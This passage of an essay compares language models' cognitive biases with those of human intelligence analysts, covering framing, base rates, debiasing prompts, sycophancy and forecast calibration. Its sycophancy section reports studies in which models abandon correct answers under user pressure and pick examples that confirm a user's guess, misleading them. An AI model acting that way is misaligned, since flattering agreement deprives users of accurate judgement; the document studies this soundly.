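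These results seem to contradict Kraishan's, and whether a model reasons doesn't explain the difference. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models were sensitive to framing and reasoning models were not. But in Kraishan's scenarios, even the models that didn't reason leaned the opposite way from people. One of them was a version of Qwen3, and in the table above another version has a 69-point gap in the human direction. The direction of the bias apparently depends on the scenarios as well as the model, so a single framing score can't describe a model in general.

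Framing often shifts the advice AI systems give without reversing it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes questions that stated a probability as either a gain or a loss. The wording changed the recommendation in 32 per cent of cases. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, a difference that would matter to a minister waiting for advice.

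A model can also be sensitive to framing without changing its choice. Jev chose the certain option in 100 per cent of responses under the gain wording of Tversky and Kahneman's problem and 97 per cent under the loss wording. But the loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points. In an edited version of the problem, Jev always chose the certain option, and the loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by 11 points. Someone who saw only the choices would think Jev was almost immune to framing, but software that used the probabilities would pass the bias on.

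A model can also score low on bias and still make poor decisions. For example, a model that always takes the certain option, even when the gamble is far better, shows no framing effect. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes the related argument that people's mental shortcuts often serve them well, so removing them all from a model isn't obviously an improvement.

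The best-known comparison of AI systems with professionals, now mainly of historical interest, is *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024), which tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on ten biases that matter in medicine. The models were told to answer as 500 invented clinicians with different specialties and levels of experience. GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75 per cent of responses when the case gave survival rates and in 12 per cent when it gave death rates. That gap of 63 percentage points compares with 34 among doctors in earlier research, according to *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025).

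The order of information also affected GPT-4's answers. It always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but did so only 26 per cent of the time when the case opened with a history of chronic lung disease. It also called a treatment inappropriate in 85 per cent of responses if the patient later died, but never if the patient recovered. Most of the biases were larger than those earlier studies had found in clinicians.

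Gemini 1.0 Pro had different biases. It showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case, and on some other tests its answers shifted in the opposite direction from people's. So even in 2024, one model's results did not reliably predict another's.

### Base rates

Models do much better with base rates, the background frequencies that Tversky and Kahneman's subjects neglected in the engineers-and-lawyers problem. In Wang and Redelmeier's study, GPT-4 correctly accounted for false positives in a screening test about 94 per cent of the time, whether the disease was common or rare.

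Jhang's problems were similar. In some, a test detects 90 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. If 1, 10 or 30 per cent of people have the condition, the chance that someone who tests positive has it is 8, 50 or 79 per cent respectively. All six model set-ups, including the small Qwen3-8B, came so close to the right answers that there was hardly any base-rate neglect to correct.

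Those problems set out the numbers clearly, so the model only had to calculate. In a small follow-up, Jhang worked the numbers into stories, and the average error was 30 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 11 for GPT-4o-mini. Each figure comes from only four problems and neither model is strong, but the story format is closer to an analyst's work, where base rates are embedded in prose or missing from the file.

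**Judging people who use base rates.** Accurate statistics about groups can still sound prejudiced. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with participants in a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues. People and models first read about a man and a woman who worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. They estimated which was the pilot, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control. Both people and models initially thought the man was more likely to be the pilot, then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

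Later in the same session, the people and models read that another man and woman had both performed surgery, and that a "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. The median ratings were 3 to 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. Vitali and Banaji call this "Bayesian hypocrisy", because the models had used a base rate about men and women and then gave someone else low ratings for doing the same.

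This criticism applies less to the models than to people. In a separate experiment, the models almost always answered that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has performed surgery is certainly a doctor, and Person X is wrong. People thought that some nurses do, so the base rate could still matter.

However, the models were just as harsh when the man and woman had both carved a pig and Person X thought the man was more likely to be a butcher. The base rate is relevant there because people who aren't butchers can carve a pig. People condemned that statement less strongly than the one about doctors. A model that reviews an analyst's draft might similarly object to a sound use of statistics. Both models are more than a year old, and their successors may react differently.

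### Conjunctions

Two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. Every bank clerk who campaigns for a cause is also a bank clerk, so a woman can't be more likely to be a clerk who campaigns than to be a clerk. She may seem to be if her description makes her sound like a campaigner. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which people broke this rule in 58.5 per cent of judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8 per cent.

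Other models do even better. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports no violations in its English tests for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, and violations in 5 per cent of them for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 per cent for Mistral Large. But in 28 to 33 per cent of tests, the same five models broke a less well-known rule, that judgements should keep moving in one direction as a dose increases.

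Jev answered the classic conjunction problem correctly in all 500 responses. On an edited version with the same logic, it was wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 conjunction problems and collected 15,000 responses, of which 54 per cent broke the conjunction rule. That is close to the human figure from the other study, but testing Jev only on the classic problem would have suggested that it never makes this error.

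Models' probability estimates also depend on whether a user asks related questions together. Jhang asked models about each event and about the combination, either in separate conversations or in one prompt. In separate conversations, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the combination 2 to 3 percentage points higher, relative to the less likely event, than they did in one prompt. Even when asked separately, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at high effort correctly rated the combination as less likely than that event on average. Asking for related probabilities together can still help a user who wants them to be consistent.

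### Doing nothing and saying no

Omission bias is a preference for harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). They favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and a second study with 490 people confirmed this.

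It's debatable whether that is an error, since many people sincerely believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. In moral dilemmas, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, and people did not. That habit is harder to defend, because no moral theory supports the contradictory answers it can produce. If an ambassador asks one day whether to evacuate the embassy and the next day whether to keep the staff there, a model with this habit may answer no both times. The ambassador could catch the problem by asking the question both ways.

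### Human remedies, tried on models

Psychologists sometimes try to reduce these biases in people by asking someone to estimate a quantity several times and averaging the answers. The average is often more accurate than a single estimate, an effect they call the crowd within. Jhang tried a version of this on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one.

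The remedy did not help in general. Of 45 comparisons planned in advance, not all of them about the remedy, 11 showed a reliable effect in some direction. Only one effect was clearly large enough to matter by Jhang's standard, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, asking for five estimates moved its answers about 10 percentage points further from the correct 100 per cent. On the same task, Sonnet 5.5's answers moved 4 points closer. Anchoring fell sharply in Qwen3-8B but rose in gpt-oss-120b.

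The method may suit people better because they can make their estimates at different times, after partly forgetting the earlier ones. When a model writes five estimates in one answer, the first is already in its context when it generates the second. In Jhang's small follow-up with stories, asking GPT-4o-mini for five estimates raised its average error from 11 to 19 points, but asking for a single answer first and then five more cut it to 6 or 7.

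Warning AI models about biases of judgement does little to reduce them. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (2025), Wang and Redelmeier told a GPT model to keep cognitive biases in mind. Its answers became 50 per cent longer and mentioned such biases over 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9 per cent. Readers might well trust the longer answers more. In *CogBias* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried debiasing prompts on three models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick whichever option came first, but made biases of judgement slightly worse.

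Changing the question has worked better than urging the model to be careful. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, 34 per cent of recommendations changed with the wording, and this fell to 7 per cent when the probabilities were converted into a standard form. When Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but the average drop of 0.015 was too small to rule out chance. Huang and colleagues subtracted a pattern associated with bias from the models' internal activity. This reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent, but the correction for biases of judgement also lowered Qwen's scores on tests of its other abilities by up to 19 percentage points.

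### Where the biases come from

Models learn mostly from text written by people who anchor and fear losses, so they may simply be imitating how such people write. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether biases come from pretraining on large amounts of text or from later finetuning on example answers. They finetuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own sets of example answers and on each other's, and measured 32 biases.

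Models that shared the first stage of training had more similar biases than models that shared the example answers. Grouping the models by first stage scored 0.10 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, and grouping them by example answers scored 0.03. The grouping is loose, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. These are small, old models whose later training was much simpler than what developers do now. The experiment also shows only when the biases arise, and something other than imitating people could have produced them at that stage.

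In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested copying more directly by asking GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B whether they would accept bets on a coin toss, such as one that wins $6 or loses $5. GPT-4o normally weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people, it weighed them 1.79 times as heavily, even though the paper presented loss aversion as a bias. The researchers had told the models to use only the information provided, so GPT-4o may have been following that instruction.

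Another of their experiments is more persuasive. The models read that two currencies were worth the same, and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. That preference isn't evidence that people like Tenits more, because 28 is more than 26. Yet both models then tended to favour Tenits, copying the choice without the reason for it. But they copied it from a prompt, and copying from training text may work differently.

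The models' habit of answering "no" to moral questions is hard to explain as imitation, because people in the same study didn't have it. Developers later train models to refuse harmful requests, which might make "no" the safer answer to any moral question, though Cheung and colleagues' comparison can't prove that. Itzhak and colleagues found a clearer example of later training affecting a bias. T5's score for accepting arguments because their conclusions were believable rose from almost zero (−0.03) before later training to 0.50 afterwards. This fits with their main result if the first stage of training determines which biases a model is prone to and later training determines how strongly they appear.

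Kraishan suggests that developers have trained models so hard to give rational answers that some now over-correct and err in the opposite direction. Jhang's tests of hindsight bias fit this idea. People who learn how something turned out usually overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. When Jhang told GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash the outcome and asked them to set it aside, they gave it slightly lower probabilities than when they hadn't been told. Without that instruction, Sonnet's estimates rose by about 4 points, so the instruction may have made it over-correct.

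A model may also treat a question differently because it recognises the experiment. That would explain Jev's perfect score on the classic conjunction problem and its failure on the edited one. But recognition doesn't always make a model more rational. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120b showed almost no framing effect at first, choosing the certain option under both wordings. When the prompt named the experiment, the model's choices under the two wordings differed by 62 percentage points, compared with about 50 in people. The gap was even larger on newly invented scenarios, whose answers the model couldn't have memorised. It seems to have simulated the result expected of a framing experiment. GPT-4 may have done something similar when Wang and Redelmeier told it to answer as a clinician.

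Over-correction can't be the full explanation, because anchoring is as famous as any of these biases and models still show it in the same direction as people. A simpler cause may be that a number in the prompt makes similar numbers more likely to come next. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found mostly human-like anchoring in six small models, including GPT-2, which had no further training to make it rational or agreeable. If this is the cause, the safest remedy is to keep irrelevant numbers out of the prompt, and an analyst who wants an independent estimate from a model should ask for it before mentioning her own.

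## Telling the reader what they want to hear

Suppose a minister believes that a neighbouring country is about to attack, and asks an analyst whether the latest troop movements confirm it. Unless the minister knows something that isn't in the file, the belief is not evidence about the troops and shouldn't affect the answer. If the analyst shifts the conclusion towards it anyway, that is politicisation. The similar failure in language models is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the cost of accuracy. The minister can't tell the two apart, since both produce a report that confirms the belief. But they have different causes, and sycophancy is much easier to detect.

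### Pressure on analysts

*Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay from the American think tank FPRI, distinguishes direct politicisation, in which someone bullies analysts into a particular answer, from indirect politicisation, in which leaders only signal which answers they will reward. Curlee's *What They Want to Hear* (2026) describes a direct case. In Baghdad in 2005, when Curlee was a junior analyst, a general sat down at Curlee's laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks from a briefing for the president and told Curlee to print the briefing, which Curlee did.

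Officials often pressure analysts indirectly by repeating a question when they dislike the answer, and analysts work out which answer would stop the questions. Officials can also choose what to ask. If they only request signs that a country is arming, the file will fill with such signs. Sometimes they ask for additions to a report. The Intercept (2024) quotes a former official who said that when US agencies planned to report Russian interference in elections, policymakers insisted on more language about another country, such as Iran.

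Fear for their careers adds to the pressure on analysts. The Carnegie Endowment noted that two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. In 2025, the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's president had not sent the gang Tren de Aragua into the United States, which weakened the administration's case in court. Curlee reports that the director of national intelligence had the council's acting chair escorted out of the building after the chair refused to reconsider the finding. The administration says it is restoring objectivity, but other analysts could see how he was treated for standing by the finding.

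Analysts can also slant conclusions to suit their own preferences. *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner, 2019) describes CIA economists who insisted for years that North Vietnam was not moving arms through a Cambodian port. They were wrong, and a later CIA history found that some of them had not wanted to give the military an excuse to expand the war into Cambodia.

### What inquiries have been able to show

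Politicisation is hard to prove, because an analyst who gives in to pressure and one who honestly agrees with the minister write the same report. Both American inquiries into the 2002 Iraq estimate found no evidence that pressure had changed its judgements. FPRI argues that it did, because analysts were candid about how little they knew until policymakers began to press them in mid-2002, and then dropped most of their doubts. The timing is consistent with that, but the analysts also had new satellite images, which they misread, and only three weeks to write the estimate.

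Better evidence comes from comparing two questions on which the same officials pressed analysts in the same months. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior intelligence officers, found that analysts searched repeatedly for links between Iraq and al-Qaida but held to their view that the two were not working together. On weapons, analysts already agreed with the policymakers, and pressure may have discouraged them from re-examining their assumptions, though the reviewers doubted that re-examining them would have changed the judgement. The reviewers left open whether pressure had made the analysis worse.

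The most thorough test came after analysts at US Central Command complained that their leaders were making the war against Islamic State look more successful than it was. Fine (2017), in *Report of Investigation on Allegations Related to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products*, told Congress that more than 30 staff from the Defense Department inspector general's office had interviewed 120 witnesses and collected over 17 million files. They also took a random sample of 140 reports and checked whether each edit between the first and final drafts made Islamic State look weaker or stronger.

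Over the whole period, the edits did not make Islamic State look significantly stronger or weaker, although in one four-month stretch more of them made it look weaker. The investigators did not substantiate the charge of distortion, yet almost half of the analysts who gave an opinion believed their leaders were skewing the intelligence. Counting edits can't show whether those analysts were right, because an analyst who expects the boss to soften a sentence may write the softer version in the first draft.

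### How training can reward agreement

Training can push a language model to tell readers what they want to hear, much as career concerns can push an analyst. Developers often ask people to compare answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so its answers score well with the reward model. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn to favour agreement, and so will the language model.

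People do seem to prefer such answers. Users in a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues rated sycophantic responses higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026). Reward models have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on questions where they had favoured the right answer. When the user suggested a wrong one, they switched to it in 12 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the reward model and the set of questions. These were small public models, and the private ones that leading developers use may do better.

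*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### How often models give way

The simplest test is to challenge a model's answer and see whether it changes. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers. When users asserted something false, models switched from a correct judgement to an incorrect one in 13 to 27.5 per cent of cases. The figure for o3, a reasoning model from 2025, was 18 per cent.

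A model that changes its answer may be correcting a real mistake. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study in which Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases, but changes from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tried to separate these possibilities in eleven recent models. They replayed short conversations in which a model had already answered a question, added one line from the user and asked for the answer again. In a control replay they left the user's line out. Subtracting the control removes the changes that would have happened anyway. The table shows the effect on 240 short moral stories, which the models had to judge "wrong" or "acceptable":

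| Model | Extra changes when the user states the opposite view (percentage points) | Extra changes when the user mildly disputes the answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the ranking by how much they changed their answers when a user stated an opinion was almost unrelated to the ranking when a user only expressed doubt. A single sycophancy score is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will respond to a particular user.

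A user's stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers had been divided than on stories where they had all agreed. Analysts mostly work on the kind of question that gets divided answers. But a model could also change an answer it had given every time. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 had called this acceptable 21 times out of 21, but called it wrong after the user stated that view.

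Moral stories have no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also used multi-step arithmetic problems. The stated opinion made Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, and it usually responded to a challenge by redoing the calculation. Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points, and mostly without showing any new working. Counting only how many answers changed would not show this difference.

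Repeated pressure has mixed effects. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three models gave way more often after several rounds of stated opinion than after one. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), most of the five models tested, which handle images as well as text, also got worse under repeated pressure. But the rate at which Grok 4.2 gave way in its written reasoning fell from 37 to 11 per cent.

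### When the user supplies the hypothesis

A user's opinion can be useful evidence, so a model that gives it some weight isn't necessarily being sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025) controlled for this by attributing the same belief either to the user or to a third party. Overall, models moved further towards the belief when it was attributed to the user. The information was the same, so the extra movement looks like deference.

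Deference can mislead a user even if every statement the model makes is true. Batista and Griffiths showed this by adapting Wason's number game for 557 people and GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even, and every participant started with 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how confident they were. Between rounds, the model gave them another three numbers.

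When the triples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent when GPT-5.1 chose the triples without special instructions. The rate was similar, at 8.4 per cent, when the researchers told the model to pick triples that fitted the user's guess. Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as models with openly sycophantic instructions did. It may have been continuing the obvious pattern rather than catering to anyone's guess, but the user is misled in either case.

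Even a perfectly rational user would be misled if she mistook the examples for a random sample. Suppose she thinks "any even numbers" and "even numbers going up by two" are equally likely. Far fewer triples fit the narrower rule, so a triple such as 8, 10, 12 is, say, ten times more likely to come up if that rule is true. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the narrower rule should rise from 50 to 91 per cent after one such triple and to 99 per cent after two. But if the model chose the triples to fit her guess, it would have chosen them whichever rule was true, so they aren't evidence for either rule.

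Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let d₀ be the evidence a user starts with, h any hypothesis, and d₁ an example that the model draws to fit the user's own guess. Averaged over all the guesses users might make and all the examples they might then see,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

As a group, users get no closer to the truth, while each of them grows surer of the guess she brought.

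### Whose bias is it?

If users can pass on their hypotheses, they might also pass on their biases. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, a study from August 2026, tested this on nine types of decision, including ones prone to anchoring, framing, loss aversion and confirmation bias. They gave eight models from 2024 the same scenarios with no earlier message from a user, with a neutral message, and with a message that displayed one of the nine biases. In their scores, 0 means no bias and 1 means strong bias:

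| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A biased message raised the score in six of the eight models, compared with no message, but most of the rise came from adding any message. In most models, the score was lower with a biased message than with a neutral one, perhaps because the open bias prompted a more careful answer.

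The models also didn't adopt the user's particular bias. For example, a message that displayed loss aversion was no more likely to produce loss aversion than a message that displayed some other bias. Confirmation bias hardly changed, whatever the user wrote. Only the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things take, rose in every model. The scores don't measure the direction of a bias, so more erratic answers could also have raised them. AI models also wrote and checked the messages, and real users may express their biases less plainly.

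Sycophancy is sometimes called a form of confirmation bias, which stretches the term. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines confirmation bias in a model as a tendency to amplify whatever the user's prompt presupposes. A human analyst with confirmation bias would defend her own hypothesis both to a minister who hoped for war and to one who feared it. A sycophantic model might agree with both ministers, giving each of them arguments for the bias they already had.

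But models can also stick to their own answers, as they did in Jhaveri and colleagues' Wason problems, where no user suggested a rule. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B proposed 14 triples that contradicted its guess for every 100 that fitted it. In Wason's study, people whose first announced rule was wrong proposed 24 per 100, and those who were right first time proposed 179.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found both stubbornness and deference in the same model. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13 per cent of the time when it could see its first choice and 33 per cent when that choice was hidden. It also gave opposing advice more weight than it gave supporting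 advice, and more weight than Bayes' rule allows. The advice didn't come from a user, so a tendency to please users can't fully explain why models yield to opposing advice.

### Asking twice with opposite leads

A user can check in a few minutes whether a model is following her lead. She gives it the same file in three separate conversations. In the first she says she expects an attack, in the second she says she doesn't, and in the third, the control, she gives no opinion. Answers vary by chance, so she should run each version several times. If the model's conclusions shift to match her stated opinions, it is following her lead.

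The same test is hard to run on a person. An analyst would remember the first question and wonder why the minister had changed sides. The minister could signal opposite preferences to two teams, but the teams might compare notes, and any difference between their reports might come from the teams rather than the signals. Central Command's investigators instead had to search old drafts and emails for signs of pressure.

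It is also easier to remove the pressure from a model than from an analyst, who can't forget what the minister wants. A user can leave her opinion out of the prompt. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes experiments in which models were much less sycophantic when users asked questions than when they made statements.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a conclusion is right. A model that starts from a false assumption may give the same wrong answer whatever the user says. The Iraq analysts might well have passed, since they already believed Iraq had the weapons and had resisted pressure over al-Qaida. The test also can't detect one-sided evidence. If officials asked only for signs of an attack, every conversation starts from the same slanted file.

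The form of the question also matters. Huang and Zhang found that pressure made models more likely to answer "no" however the question was phrased. A user who asks "Will they attack?" in one conversation and "Will they hold back?" in the other could mistake two "no" answers for a change of view, so she should ask the model to state its conclusion in full. She should also compare the evidence in the answers, because the model can reach the same conclusion both times while selecting facts that suit the view she stated in each conversation.

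Finally, a pair of short conversations may not show what happens in a long one. Most earlier tests used only short exchanges, so *SPINE* (2026) tests models over as many as 25 turns, with each challenge written in response to the model's last reply. After an hour of arguing with a model, a user should ask the question again in a new conversation before relying on the answer.

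## Confidence and forecasting

Forecasts offer the fairest comparison of human and AI judgement. A person and a model can both estimate the chance that a country will attack its neighbour within a month, and once the month is over, anyone can see whether it did. Nobody has to decide afterwards what counts as a good answer. One forecast isn't enough, because an analyst who gave war a 30 per cent chance hasn't necessarily made a mistake if war breaks out, but luck mostly evens out over hundreds of forecasts.

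### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. Let f be the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for one forecast is

(f − o)²

and her overall score is the average across all her forecasts. If she says 90 per cent and the event happens, she scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If it doesn't happen, she scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The 2002 estimate stated without qualification that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Read as a probability of 100 per cent, that statement scores 1, the worst result possible.

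Exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. Suppose the forecaster believes an event has a 70 per cent chance. If she says so, she can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 90 per cent to sound decisive, or 50 per cent to be safe, she can expect 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, which is the standard name.

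A low Brier score can also come from easy questions. If one in ten of the coups that people ask about takes place, someone who always answers 10 per cent scores 0.09 without studying any of the cases. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with a forecast that gives only the base rate. Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly for the same reason.

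A calibration curve shows whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident. Her forecasts are grouped by stated probability, which runs along the horizontal axis, and the vertical axis shows how often the events in each group happened. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If events she rated at 90 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time, and those she rated at 10 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time, the curve is flatter than the diagonal and she is overconfident. If events she rated at 75 per cent almost always happen and those she rated at 25 per cent almost never do, the curve is steeper than the diagonal and she is underconfident.

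### Pundits, superforecasters and working analysts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would come next. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert divided ten points between three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

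According to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock scored 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. About 15 per cent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 per cent of their sure things did not. If "sure" means 100 per cent, the forecasts of sure things have an average Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than always saying 50 per cent. Tetlock compared the experts to a dart-throwing chimp. But Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that other people did worse than the experts and simple algorithms did better.

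Later researchers ran forecasting tournaments open to volunteers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes one in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, so their success wasn't just luck. The better forecasters were more open-minded, knew more about politics and scored higher on cognitive ability. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited more than 2,000 people, called its most accurate group "superforecasters". Its participants as a whole were moderately overconfident. Outcomes they gave a 95 per cent chance happened closer to 85 per cent of the time.

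None of this measures the forecasts intelligence analysts write for governments. Most agencies don't track how accurate their forecasts are, and analysts often write "could" or "might", which are too vague to score. One Canadian unit did attach numerical probabilities to its forecasts in internal drafts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 of them against events. Fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa made these forecasts between 2005 and 2011. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would launch an offensive war within six months.

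The average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes split into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The first number is the score for always stating the base rate. The analysts improved on that score by 0.182 because they could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't, but poor calibration worsened their score by 0.016. Their forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best of Tetlock's experts.

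The analysts' limited miscalibration came mainly from underconfidence. Tversky and Kahneman reported the opposite error, overconfidence, which is also what most people expect of experts. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, the researchers remark that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are usually right. The analysts were even more underconfident on hard and important questions, although hard questions usually make people overconfident.

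A consistent error like this is easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes used a formula that pushes every probability away from 50 per cent:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

With a = 2.2, the value that worked best, a forecast of 75 per cent becomes 92 per cent. The adjustment cut the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts, since it would make an overconfident unit's forecasts worse.

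The study left out forecasts that were too vague to score. When Mandel and Barnes counted the unclear outcomes as partial or unknown, the Brier score rose only to 0.090, and when they treated every "might" as 50 per cent, it was 0.097. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts expressed in words such as "likely". It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics explained the result.

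Friedman (2025) found the opposite in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, mostly in staff college classrooms. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time. At that rate, their 90 per cent answers have an average Brier score of about 0.35. Of those surveyed, 96 per cent would have done better by making every answer less certain. Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence.

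The two studies measured different things. Friedman's officials answered a survey from intuition, while the Canadian analysts had to be ready to defend their forecasts, which were reviewed by a manager and often several colleagues. Such review may turn overconfident hunches into cautious reports. But the people and the questions also differed, and the Canadian unit may have been unusually good, since Friedman mentions smaller studies of American intelligence forecasts with mixed results. An agency could test the effect of review by recording each analyst's private probability beforehand and comparing it with the one in the final report.

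Overconfidence doesn't seem inevitable in trained people working under scrutiny. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that agencies which train analysts only to beware of overconfidence could make them underconfident, and their reports less informative to decision-makers. Without such scrutiny, a personal stake can badly distort people's forecasts. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that the doctors and scientists in charge of trials gave them, on average, a 72 per cent chance of closing on time, but only 13 per cent of the trials did.

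### Keeping the outcome out of the test

Contamination also affects forecasting tests, where researchers call it leakage. A current model asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl may have read reports of the game in training. Researchers can reduce the risk by asking only about events that occur after the training data ends, but a model with a search tool may still find the outcome. Even a page dated before the event may contain a later update.

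When two forecasters have similar scores, a few leaked answers can account for the difference. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system called AIA Forecaster that scored 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds whose outcomes were already known, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast (lower is better). The system's developers found that leaks affected 1.65 per cent of its search results. If leaks had given away the answers to just 3 per cent of the questions, that would be enough to explain the 0.003 lead.

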